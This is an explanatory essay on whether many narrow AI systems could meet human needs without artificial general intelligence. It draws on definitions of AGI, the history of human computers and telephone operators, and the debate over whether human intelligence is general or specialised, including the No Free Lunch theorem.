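# Whether narrow AI can gradually cover human needs without becoming artificial general intelligence

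## What would it mean for narrow AI to cover human needs?

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software that does one task or a small, fixed set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system that can do, or learn to do, about the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues against building AGI, notes that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began with the aim of building it. Some critics think AGI is unnecessary. Specialised machines have long been taking over human work, and these critics think they could continue to do so until people have no remaining needs that require AGI.

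The argument runs as follows:

1. Humans are specialised. They do well at the tasks for which evolution and training have fitted them, and badly at most others.
2. Machines already replace people task by task, as electronic computers replaced the clerks who calculated by hand, and the machines that did so were not general.
3. The process can continue. For any task that people need done, somebody can build a machine that does it.
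4. Therefore nobody ever needs a general machine.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues including Yann LeCun (2026), argues that humans are specialised but still useful, so a machine need not be general to be useful. Karl von Wendt's essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* compares AI with earlier inventions. Cars cannot fly, aircraft are no good for a trip to the supermarket, and neither can wash dishes, yet together such single-purpose inventions would look like magic to someone from the 17th century. Von Wendt thinks many narrow AI systems, working with one another and with people, could likewise achieve almost anything. He concedes that an AGI able to improve itself would achieve more, but argues that people can have a very good future without it.

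The argument depends most on the third premise, and Aguirre gives the best short reason for believing it. Engineers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to raise a score. Aguirre thinks they could probably construct such a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do, and train a narrow system to beat the person. For a task to be discrete and well-defined, someone has to be able to separate it from its surroundings and specify in numbers what doing it well would be. Chess easily meets these conditions, but "Look after my father while I'm away" does not, at least until somebody has broken it into parts, and it isn't obvious that the parts add up to the original request.

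The argument also has a logical gap. Even if a narrow machine can be built for every task, it doesn't follow that one stock of machines can handle all tasks, because needs change and a machine for each new need has to be built after the need arises. The premise about human specialisation matters less than its position at the top of the list suggests, since narrow machines might still take over people's tasks one at a time even if people were thoroughly general. The premise does block the objection that human work must require generality because the humans who do it are general.

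### Narrow, general and in between

An AI system's breadth is separate from its skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to classify systems in a grid with six levels of performance and two columns, narrow and general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, is at the highest level of the narrow column because it outperforms every human at its task. The ChatGPT of 2023 is near the lowest level of the general column, under the label "Emerging AGI". A narrow system can therefore improve without limit and still be narrow.

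*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) defines narrow AI partly by its inability to flexibly interpret its task in the context of the wider world. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that a self-driving car will not produce a legal chess move if someone holds a chessboard in front of its camera, and that the best chess program cannot find its way to city hall. They nevertheless deny that there is a sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. Every intelligence, including ours, achieves some goals in some environments and fails elsewhere, and there is no neutral way to weigh all the possible goals against each other. If they are right, a growing set of narrow systems will not turn into AGI on any particular day, and people will disagree in good faith about whether it has happened.

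People already disagree about what counts as AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper on military technology, for systems usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. Definitions also set different bars. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while Aguirre's "full" AGI works at or above top expert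 level on essentially every cognitive task, which no human does. The lower bar is the relevant one for the argument about replacement, since the people machines would replace are mostly not top experts in everything. Even if Huang is right and a general machine exists, it is still an open question whether anybody needs one.

Being able to do a task is different from being able to learn it. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by which of these abilities they require, and then by scope, from anything at all down to the important things that humans can do. Under Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, AGI is AI that does not specialise in particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a person can. Morris and colleagues also treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. A thousand narrow systems might each do its job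 perfectly without any of them being able to learn a new one.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject AGI as a goal and propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, meaning intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond the human range. A single system that met this description would count as AGI under any definition that counts the ability to learn. They object mainly to the word "general" and to the hope that one architecture will suffice, and they don't propose stopping at fixed-purpose tools. So they support the claim that humans are specialised, but not the conclusion that narrow machines are enough.

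The conclusion requires high *coverage*, which is the share of the tasks people need done that some available machine can do acceptably. Suppose people need 1,000 tasks done and machines of any kind can do 950, so coverage is 95 per cent. If new circumstances add 100 tasks that nobody has built a machine to do, coverage drops to 950 out of 1,100, or about 86 per cent, though no machine has got any worse. Coverage also depends on what counts as acceptable. The standard could be matching a person's work at any price, or matching it at no more than a person's price, and employers may prefer a machine that does the work somewhat worse for far less money.

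### Three readings of "without AGI"

People who say that narrow AI could cover human needs "without AGI" may mean at least three things. On the *single-system* reading, no single system is general. On the stricter *construction* reading, nobody uses a general model even to build the narrow ones. On the *collective* reading, the narrow systems taken together are not general either.

The choice of reading affects whether we would say that an imaginary hospital run on four programs has AGI. One program schedules staff and operating theatres, another interprets scans, another calculates drug doses, and the last keeps the records. The dosing program cannot interpret a scan, and the scheduling program has no information about drugs. On the single-system reading, the hospital has no AGI, and if the software works, the example slightly supports the argument that narrow AI can cover human needs without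 becoming AGI.

The construction reading depends on how the suppliers built the systems. Clinical records are full of free text, so the makers of the record-keeper may well have started from a *foundation model*. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case clinical notes. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished but serves as the common base for many task-specific ones. By 2021, they reported, nearly all the best language-processing systems were adapted from a handful of these models. A record-keeper built this way does one job in the hospital, but it exists because somebody first built something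 broad. The same is true of a scheduler whose code a general model wrote, even if that model never runs in the hospital. On the construction reading, then, this hospital fails. It would pass if the suppliers had trained all four systems from scratch on hospital data and written the rest by hand.

A foundation model is not automatically AGI, so doing "without AGI" does not strictly require forbidding every broadly trained model. The "Tool AI" that Aguirre's essay recommends may include general-purpose models of roughly human competence, if people keep them under control. He objects to combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system, not to breadth alone.

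The collective reading treats the four systems as connected. When a scan shows internal bleeding, the dosing program stops the patient's blood thinner, the scheduler finds an operating theatre, and the record-keeper files it all. Burnell and colleagues, writing about how to test AI, advise evaluating a system as a whole, including any tools and modules its makers have built in, and they note that the human brain also has specialised modules. On that view, the connected hospital can count as one system despite its separate parts, and what matters is the range of things it can do. That range is wider than any single part's but still narrow, since the hospital cannot teach a class or handle a disease that none of its parts has data on.

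A larger collection could add systems for law, teaching, farming and other fields, much like Eric Drexler's proposal for many bounded AI services that work for users and for each other. It could also include a component that detects when no existing system fits a problem and has a new one built. Such a collection could do most things and learn the rest. It would differ from AGI, as defined at the start, only in the word "single", which is a weak basis for claiming that nobody built a general machine. Von Wendt admits that interacting narrow systems might together form something like an AGI, with goals of its own, and he wants safeguards for sets of systems as well as for individual ones.

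The AGI Society, however, warns in its assessment of Astra against crediting one system with what several have shown between them. Its example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced a proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. That does not show that Astra could have found the proof. Burnell and colleagues also see a drawback in their own approach, since judging the whole can resemble deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. These points are reasonably consistent if the test is whether the parts regularly operate as a unit. By that test, a list of products from different companies is not an agent, but a network that routes problems, passes results around and repairs its own gaps is much harder to rule out.

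In most real hospitals, staff connect the systems. A nurse, for example, notices that the dose on the screen makes no sense for the patient. Von Wendt expects this arrangement to last, with people choosing the problems for narrow AI and applying the results. Such a hospital can avoid AGI on both the single-system and collective readings, but only because humans supply the missing breadth, so it isn't evidence for the stronger claim that machines could cover everything.

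### Needs are wider than paid work

Many definitions of advanced AI are based on paid work. Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Payment is a convenient measure because wages put a number on tasks that would otherwise be hard to compare.

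Paid work is a poor guide to what people need. Parents raise children, and families nurse their sick and keep old people company, mostly for no wage. A machine could master every paid occupation and still do none of this. Morris and colleagues similarly criticize the OpenAI definition because artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value. Care is harder still to cover when the need is for a particular person. Someone who is lonely may want a visit from her brother, and a machine can't meet that need by doing what he does. Whether to count such needs is partly a decision about values, so anyone who claims complete coverage ought to say whether they counted them.

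Physical work also complicates the comparison. Morris and colleagues leave bodily tasks out of their requirements for AGI, arguing that robotics lags behind and that the term is about thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues object to definitions that include only "cognitive" tasks and so omit things like walking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that gripping an object with five fingers takes intelligence too. However AGI is defined, machines that cover human needs have to include some that cook, lay pipes and turn a patient over in bed. AGI in the usual sense might do none of these, so achieving it would not guarantee that human needs are covered. Nor would covering today's needs guarantee AGI, because a fixed set of systems could meet them without learning anything new.

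So far, the machines that do physical work largely fit the argument. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, developers build and evaluate most of them for a stated set of tasks, settings and platforms. The survey treats generality in robots as relative to a scope, a standard of performance and a budget. It counts a robot as general if the robot's own learning can meet new demands without engineers redesigning it for each task. A household could keep its floors clean with machines that fail this test.

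### Kurzweil, Bostrom and the farm

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that the era of narrow AI was well under way, with software doing specific jobs at human level or better. He expected that as developers refined their methods and combined them into more intricate designs, "narrow AI will continue to become less narrow" (quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel). Kurzweil thought this gradual takeover of tasks would lead to general AI, so anyone who argues that AI will stay narrow has to explain why developers would stop combining their methods.

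Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), accepted that software would outperform people at more and more specific tasks. He thought that further, profound issues would arise only with machine intellects general enough to "substitute for humans across the board". Bostrom was thinking of single machine minds. Those who argue for narrow AI in effect accept his threshold, but propose to reach it with many specialized systems.

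Job losses can't show whether anyone has crossed the line to human-level intelligence. Most people once worked on farms, and machinery and other changes have since removed nearly all of those jobs in rich countries, yet tractors and combine harvesters don't have human-level intelligence. Farm history does support the second premise, since it shows that machines with no general ability can displace people on an enormous scale. It supports the third much less, because the displaced workers and their children moved to other work, much of which had not existed before, that the farm machines could not do.

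## What happened when machines replaced human computers?

Until the middle of the 20th century, the word "computer" usually meant a person. Human computers calculated by hand the figures that astronomers, navigators, gunners and aircraft designers needed, until electronic machines took over nearly all of this work. The argument for narrow AI relies on cases like this. The employers of human computers left good records, so we can check which machines replaced them and how general those machines were.

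### De Prony's workshop

In the 1790s, the French revolutionary government adopted decimal units for angles, which made the existing trigonometric tables useless. It asked Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, to produce new ones. It also wanted logarithms, which let people multiply by adding, for every whole number up to 200,000. In an 1824 speech, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled realising that he would not live long enough to finish by the old methods. Then he came across Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop, opened it at the chapter on dividing up the work of making pins, and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way.

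De Prony formed three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew mathematics well used them to calculate the top row of each sheet, and a much larger third group filled in the other 99 rows. Its members only had to add and subtract, which each of them did 900 to 1,000 times a day. The workshop produced about 2.3 million numbers, and de Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of them came directly from a formula.

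De Prony put the third group at 70 or 80 people, although surviving pay lists suggest that only about 20 worked on the tables at any one time. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Charles Babbage reported that nine-tenths of the group knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and that they usually made fewer mistakes than the people who knew more.

### Squares by addition

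The method of differences let people with so little training make the tables. For example, the squares of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. Subtracting each square from the next gives the first differences, which are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Subtracting each of those from the next gives the second differences, which are always 2.

A worker who knows this can find each square without multiplying. To find the next one, she adds 2 to the last first difference, 7, and gets 9. Then she adds 9 to the last square, 16, and gets 25. Repeating the two steps gives 9 + 2 = 11 and 25 + 11 = 36, and she can continue indefinitely. The method works because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which grows by 2 each time n grows by 1. Cubes need a third column of differences, fourth powers need a fourth, and so on.

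The differences between logarithms never become constant, but over a short stretch a formula made of squares, cubes and higher powers can match the logarithms very closely. De Prony's workers could therefore fill a sheet of 100 rows by addition, then start again from a new top row. The workshop did each calculation twice, with good reason, since one slip would spoil every row below it.

Babbage used the squares to persuade his readers that a machine could do the third group's job. He asked them to imagine three clocks, each with one hand, that strike the number they point to when somebody pulls a string. Clock A starts at 1, B at 3 and C at 2. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one division, and each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one. A strikes 1, the first square. B strikes 3, which moves A to 4, and C strikes 2, which moves B to 5. On the next round, A strikes 4, and B's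 five strokes move A to 9.

Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do this with gears. According to *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* (Grier, 2001), he claimed that it would have cut de Prony's staff from 96 to 12. The top two groups together had about 12 people, so Babbage was proposing to replace almost exactly the people who only added and subtracted.

Nobody in 1790 could have built a machine that made a table of logarithms on command. But once the mathematicians had reduced the job to long columns of additions, an adding machine could in principle do nearly all of it. The additions satisfy Aguirre's condition that a task be discrete and well-defined, but only because about a dozen better-trained people had defined them. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, thinks the middle group deserves more attention than it usually gets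 because its members turned advanced mathematics into step-by-step procedures, which somebody has to do before either an unskilled worker or a machine can take over.

Babbage also noticed that dividing work saves money even without machines, because an employer can pay for exactly the skill each step needs. He calculated that pins from an English factory would have cost three and three-quarter times as much if the best-paid worker had done every step. Employers therefore had a reason to break jobs into simple steps long before anyone could mechanise those steps.

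### A century of narrow machines

Babbage never finished his engine. The first commercially successful calculating machine was the Arithmometer, which dates from 1820 but was not widely used until the 1870s. It did only arithmetic, so it was narrow by any definition. Daston argues that such machines may have increased the number of people involved in calculation. If the machines had been enough to replace human computers, the occupation should have begun to shrink around the 1870s.

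Her best evidence comes from Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, which published astronomical tables for sailors. In 1928 the office wanted to rent a Hollerith punched-card machine to calculate positions of the Moon. Staff would have to punch 12 million figures onto 300,000 cards. The estimated bill was £607, compared with £500 a year for doing the work by hand. Under the old system, a superintendent could tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished pages four or five months later. Leslie Comrie, who brought in the machines, had to split that job among six or seven people and give them 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation.

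The new methods were still at least 20 per cent cheaper overall, partly because the office could now hire young women on low wages instead of expensive specialists. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway and used the same kind of machine, advised, "First organize, then mechanize."

The biggest human computing organisation in the world, the Mathematical Tables Project, opened after all this, in New York in 1938. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), a US government agency, funded it to give work to the unemployed. NIST's *Prehistory*, a short history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the project's peak staff at about 450. Most of them only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in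 red. According to a sign on the wall, black plus black makes black, red plus red makes red, and any sheet with a mixed pair should go to Group 2. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but could not find a job as a mathematician, planned the calculations. She and the other leaders kept the few adding machines for working out starting values and checking results.

The project's size is weak evidence that the economy still needed so many human computers. Roegel (2017) points out in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms* that the project's purpose was less to finish quickly than to keep people busy, and the WPA required labour-intensive methods. But the project took de Prony's method about as far as it could go. Blanch got reliable tables of advanced functions from people who, individually, could do almost no mathematics.

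The women who worked as computers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia are better evidence of real demand. Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became part of NASA in 1958. *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) records five computers there in 1935 and 75 in 1942. By 1946 the department had trained about 400. They used desk calculators that could multiply and find square roots, and a 1942 report claimed that they did more in a morning than an engineer alone could finish in a day.

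Arithmetic was only part of the human computers' job at Langley. They also read air pressures from photographs of liquid-filled tubes in the wind tunnels, decided how to organise the calculations, and plotted the results. According to Smithsonian magazine's *"Hidden Figures" and Human Computers* (2018), the historian Paul Ceruzzi concluded from a 1942 memo about the laboratory that the work took skill and judgment. Some of the women devised new methods or wrote research reports with the engineers. Desk calculators made the human computers faster, and during the war Langley responded by hiring more people for the job.

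### A machine for any calculation

Human computing declined steeply as an occupation only after programmable electronic computers arrived. In 1940, half the people at the Mathematical Tables Project still used pencil and paper, according to a Christian Science Monitor review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human*. IBM began selling its 701 computer in 1952, and by the 1960s machines were doing nearly all such work.

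A desk calculator does one operation at a time, and a person has to write down the answer, decide what comes next and enter the new numbers. A programmable computer stores the whole sequence of steps along with the results so far. It can do everything de Prony's third group did, and it can do a different job when given a different program. That makes it worth automating even a calculation needed only once, which would never have justified building a special machine.

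Alan Turing had worked out the theory in 1936 by analysing a human computer. He pictured a person calculating on squared paper who can look at only a few symbols at a time and be in only a limited number of "states of mind". The symbols and the state determine what the person writes and where he looks next. Turing's imaginary machine has a tape in place of the paper and a finite table of rules in place of the states of mind. He then proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can read a description of any other from its tape and do whatever that machine would do. It could therefore imitate any clerk who followed fixed rules, whereas Babbage had wanted to mechanise one kind of clerk.

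So the second premise of the argument needs correcting. The machines that ended human computing as an occupation were general in an important sense, because they could run any program that fitted in their memory. Narrow calculating machines had been available for about 70 years without ending it.

This kind of generality is still far from AGI. Suppose someone in 1952 programs a computer to print square numbers by the method of differences. If she then wants a table of prime numbers, a person must first think of a method and write it as a program. The computer would also run a program for diagnosing illness or translating Russian, but it couldn't come up with either program itself. AGI, as defined at the start, has to be able to do such tasks or learn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes a Turing machine program as a method that a human being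 could work through "without exercising any insight, intuition, or ingenuity", though finding the method may take all three.

If AGI is possible as a program, a universal machine with enough memory and time could run it. That removes one obstacle to building AGI without bringing anybody closer to knowing what the program would be. It doesn't prove that every mental ability can be a program, either. Turing's thesis concerned mechanical methods of calculation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that some modern claims under the same name are "at best very distant relatives" of it. (Whether universality makes *people* general is a separate argument.)

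With that correction, the history still supports the case for narrow AI fairly well. Machines replaced human computers "without AGI" on both the single-system and the construction readings, because the programs were narrow and nobody needed a broadly trained model to write them. But this depended on people continuing to choose the problems, find the methods and turn them into instructions. De Prony's first two groups had done the same work, and after 1950 the people doing it were increasingly programmers.

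### Where the workers went

Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, writes that the electronic computer made human computers "jobless". The occupation did disappear, but many of the people in it found related work. Grier reports that human computers took jobs operating the new machines or checked programs by recalculating the results. At Langley, a group of human computers under Sara Bullock programmed the Bell electronic computer that NACA acquired in 1947.

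Langley closed its West Area Computer Unit, originally a segregated section for Black women, on 5 May 1958. Thompson's memo on the dissolution (1958) assigns each of the ten remaining women to a new post. Dorothy Vaughan went to the Analytical Computing Branch, and the other nine went to research groups, mostly working on wind tunnels and aerodynamics. The laboratory was still hiring computers in 1967, when Christine Darden joined. She had studied programming at college, but spent five years computing and programming without promotion. She then moved into research on sonic booms and eventually earned a doctorate in engineering.

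These careers probably make the transition look easier than it would generally be. Most of Langley's computers had degrees, and the laboratory often hired men with similar qualifications as junior engineers, at $2,600 a year instead of $1,440. Many of the women were capable of more than the job required, so they had other abilities to use when it disappeared. The Mathematical Tables Project employed people with far less education. Most of them can't have lost their jobs to electronic computers, because the WPA ended its funding in early 1943, before there were any to buy. The project continued with other funding until 1948, when several members moved to a new computing laboratory at the National Bureau of Standards. Historians have mostly followed the later careers of the project's senior mathematicians.

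The narrow machines also created jobs that did not last. Weber lists punched-card operators, such as the women who prepared cards for the Hollerith machines, among the occupations that have vanished.

### Telephone operators and the 1950 census

Telephone operators make a useful comparison because the machines that replaced them really were narrow. Early in the 20th century, operators connected each call by plugging a cord into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US network. These switches could only connect one telephone to another. Customers took over part of the operator's work, since they now had to dial the number themselves.

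*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compared cities that switched to dialling at different times. It found that the change eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in a city but did not reduce employment among the young women who entered the labour market afterwards. Secretarial work, restaurant work and other jobs grew enough to make up for the loss. But ten years after the change, women who had already been operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

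This is stronger evidence for the narrow-AI argument than human computing, because it involved no general-purpose machine. As with farm machinery, though, the next generation of workers moved into work that the machines could not do.

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen traced what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Some, such as boarding-house keepers, had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Others, such as telegraph operators, had disappeared because a different technology made the service obsolete. Bessen could attribute only the disappearance of lift operators largely to automation. Where machines took over part of the work in other occupations, people still did the rest.

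Bessen's figure of one in 271 is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that narrow machines can take over human work one job at a time, because it counts only occupations that disappeared entirely. Telephone operators do not count as eliminated because the occupation still existed in 2010, even though machines had taken most of their jobs. Human computers do not count either, because the 1950 census did not list them separately. Bessen's period also ends before foundation models arrived, so his count is of little use for judging what current AI systems can do.

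The disappearance of human computers refutes the claim that only a general intelligence can replace people in work that takes a trained mind, but it doesn't show what proportion of other work narrow machines could take over. People cite human computers because machines did replace them, and their work was unusually well suited to automation. Each calculation had a checkable right answer, the inputs and outputs were already numbers on paper, and an astronomer who needed a logarithm did not care who had worked it out. Connecting telephone calls is similar, since the caller wants to reach a particular number. Nursing, teaching and running a business differ on most of these points.

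To estimate coverage, we would need a sample of tasks chosen without regard to whether they had been automated. The sample would have to include tasks that automation creates, such as writing the 100 or more sets of instructions that Comrie's staff needed to calculate the Moon's transit.

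## Are humans general, or specialised?

Several prominent writers on AI think humans are specialised, which is the first premise of the argument for narrow AI. Christine Darden moved from computing and programming to research on sonic booms, which no desk calculator has done. The obvious explanation is that people have general intelligence and calculators don't, but these writers reject it.

### The case for specialisation

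The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs." A squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and a calculator is far better than we are at arithmetic. He infers that intelligence has many dimensions, and that human minds are specialised because they evolved to keep our species alive on this planet. He compares minds with physical machines, which as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, although no one machine beats an average person at everything he or she does. He expects AI to turn out the same way, with hundreds of different kinds of mind, none of them general-purpose.

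Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, was blunter on a podcast in December 2025. He said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that our belief in our own generality is "simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months later he set out the argument in full with Goldfeder and other colleagues. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever. Computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that beats him isn't very hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. LeCun attributes this to brains not having enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

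In their view, we overlook such limits because we can't perceive our own blind spots. We define generality by the range of things humans can do, then cite humans as the best example of it, which is circular. They also point to Moravec's paradox: walking is easy for us but hard for computers, while chess is hard for us but turned out to be much easier for computers. They think a task feels easy to us if our ancestors' survival depended on it, however complicated it is.

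The charge of circularity is fair, but the Carlsen example shows that the best human plays chess worse than a machine, not that humans can do only a few things. Skill is separate from breadth, since a chess program that lost to every club player in 1975 was as narrow as today's best programs. Carlsen can also explain a game to a journalist afterwards, which the program that beats him can't do.

Tasks that people can't do at all are better evidence that humans are specialised. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention detecting electric fields in water and calculating a hundred digits of pi in one's head. But people know about these limits and have built instruments and computers to get round them, so how many such tasks there are depends partly on whether we count what people can do with tools.

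### Counting the possible tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also write that the space of possible functions is unimaginably vast and that humans can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of it. A function is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. For example, parents might use a rule to decide whether to call a doctor, based on whether their child has a fever, a cough or a rash. The three yes/no inputs have 2^3 = 8 combinations, and each combination can lead to a yes or a no, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. In general, n yes/no inputs allow 2^(2^n) rules. Ten symptoms have 1,024 combinations and allow 2^1,024 rules, or about 1.8 × 10^308, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

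Someone with enough patience could memorise any one of the ten-symptom rules, since it is a list of 1,024 answers. With 100 symptoms, the list would have about 1.3 × 10^30 answers, and nobody could store it. People can use a rule of that size only if it has a pattern, such as "call if the child has more than five symptoms", that makes the list unnecessary. So people can handle almost none of the possible functions, and the same is true of every computer that anyone will ever build.

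Learning has a similar limit. Suppose you move into a house where the lamp on the stairs has two switches, one upstairs and one downstairs. Each of the four combinations of switch positions could leave the lamp on or off, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible rules. You try three combinations and find that the lamp is off when both switches are down and on when exactly one is up. Only two of the 16 rules fit these results.

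| Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Lamp under rule A | Lamp under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off | Off |
| Down | Up | On | On |
| Up | Down | On | On |
| Up | Up | On | Off |

The two rules disagree about the fourth combination, so any guess will be right under only one of them. The same is true for each of the other seven possible outcomes of the first three trials. Any method of guessing is therefore right for eight of the 16 rules, which is no better than tossing a coin.

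This is a small case of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain the general version in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Averaged over all possible yes/no classification problems, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right, for the same reason as with the lamp. However many cases a learner has seen, half of the rules that still fit predict yes for the next case and half predict no.

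Most people would nevertheless guess that the lamp goes off when both switches are up, because that is how electricians usually wire stairs. They brought that assumption to the three trials, and a learner without any such assumptions can't do better than 50 per cent. Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to rule out any definition of AGI that requires a system to do everything computable. They also use it to argue that specialised systems will outperform broad ones.

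### Why the averages mislead

The theorem gives every possible rule the same weight, but in the real world some rules are more likely than others. Goldblum and colleagues measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A short program can produce data with a pattern, while random data need a program about as long as the data themselves. Very few possible rules have a pattern. Of all the ten-symptom rules, written out as strings of 1,024 ones and zeros, at most about one in 500,000 has a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string.

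Almost all the rules that people can't learn are therefore patternless lists, and nobody needs a machine for those either. Real data do contain patterns. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the answers in a range of real datasets far below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the rules behind them were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though they had no spatial structure, and the researchers could prove limits on the networks' error rates for new cases. They explain this by arguing that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns and that most real problems contain some.

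One kind of learner can therefore do well on many real problems, though these experiments did not produce a single trained network that could do all of them. They also don't rule out important blind spots in people. For example, predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is a useful task with plenty of structure, but nobody can do it by looking at the sequence. We can't infer how many such tasks there are from the number 10^308.

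An essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017 in support of Kevin Kelly, concedes that the No Free Lunch theorem covers possibilities that may never arise, and proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" instead. No organism could withstand heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas, because adapting to one environment makes an organism less fit for another. The essay applies the same reasoning to minds. One reader replied that No Free Lunch theorems don't stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only for a mind that is as good as its resources allow, and humans may be a long way from that limit. In a later note under the essay, the writer admits that single AI agents now do very well across multiple tasks, and predicts human-equivalent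 "general" AI within the writer's own lifetime.

The no-free-lunch theorem does not show that humans are specialised. It implies that a person, a lizard and a tossed coin do equally well on average across all possible problems, so that average can't be used to judge whether people are more general than a chess program.

### General or universal?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X that he was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined universal intelligence in 2007 as a weighted sum of an agent's scores in every computable environment:

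Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-digit program has a weight of about a millionth. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody knows what a person would score. The Intrinsic Perspective predicts that even Einstein would do badly, because most possible problems are like finding the two pixels on a screen that have exactly the same colour.

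Nobody in the dispute thinks people are universal in this sense. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and gave two reasons. The theoretical one, The Decoder reports, is that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, and such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the same is true of foundation models.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or attention. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but even if so, we can in practice deal with only a small fraction of the possible problems. Kevin Kelly made much the same point in 2017, writing that all computation is equivalent only if we ignore time. A modern processor can do a billion additions in a second. At the pace of de Prony's workers, about 1,000 additions a day, one person would need about 2,700 years to do the same. A person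 could in theory work through a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, but a lifetime would be far too short to work out one move.

The Turing-machine argument has another weakness. If Turing universality were enough for general intelligence, the machines that replaced human computers would have had it, and every laptop would have it now.

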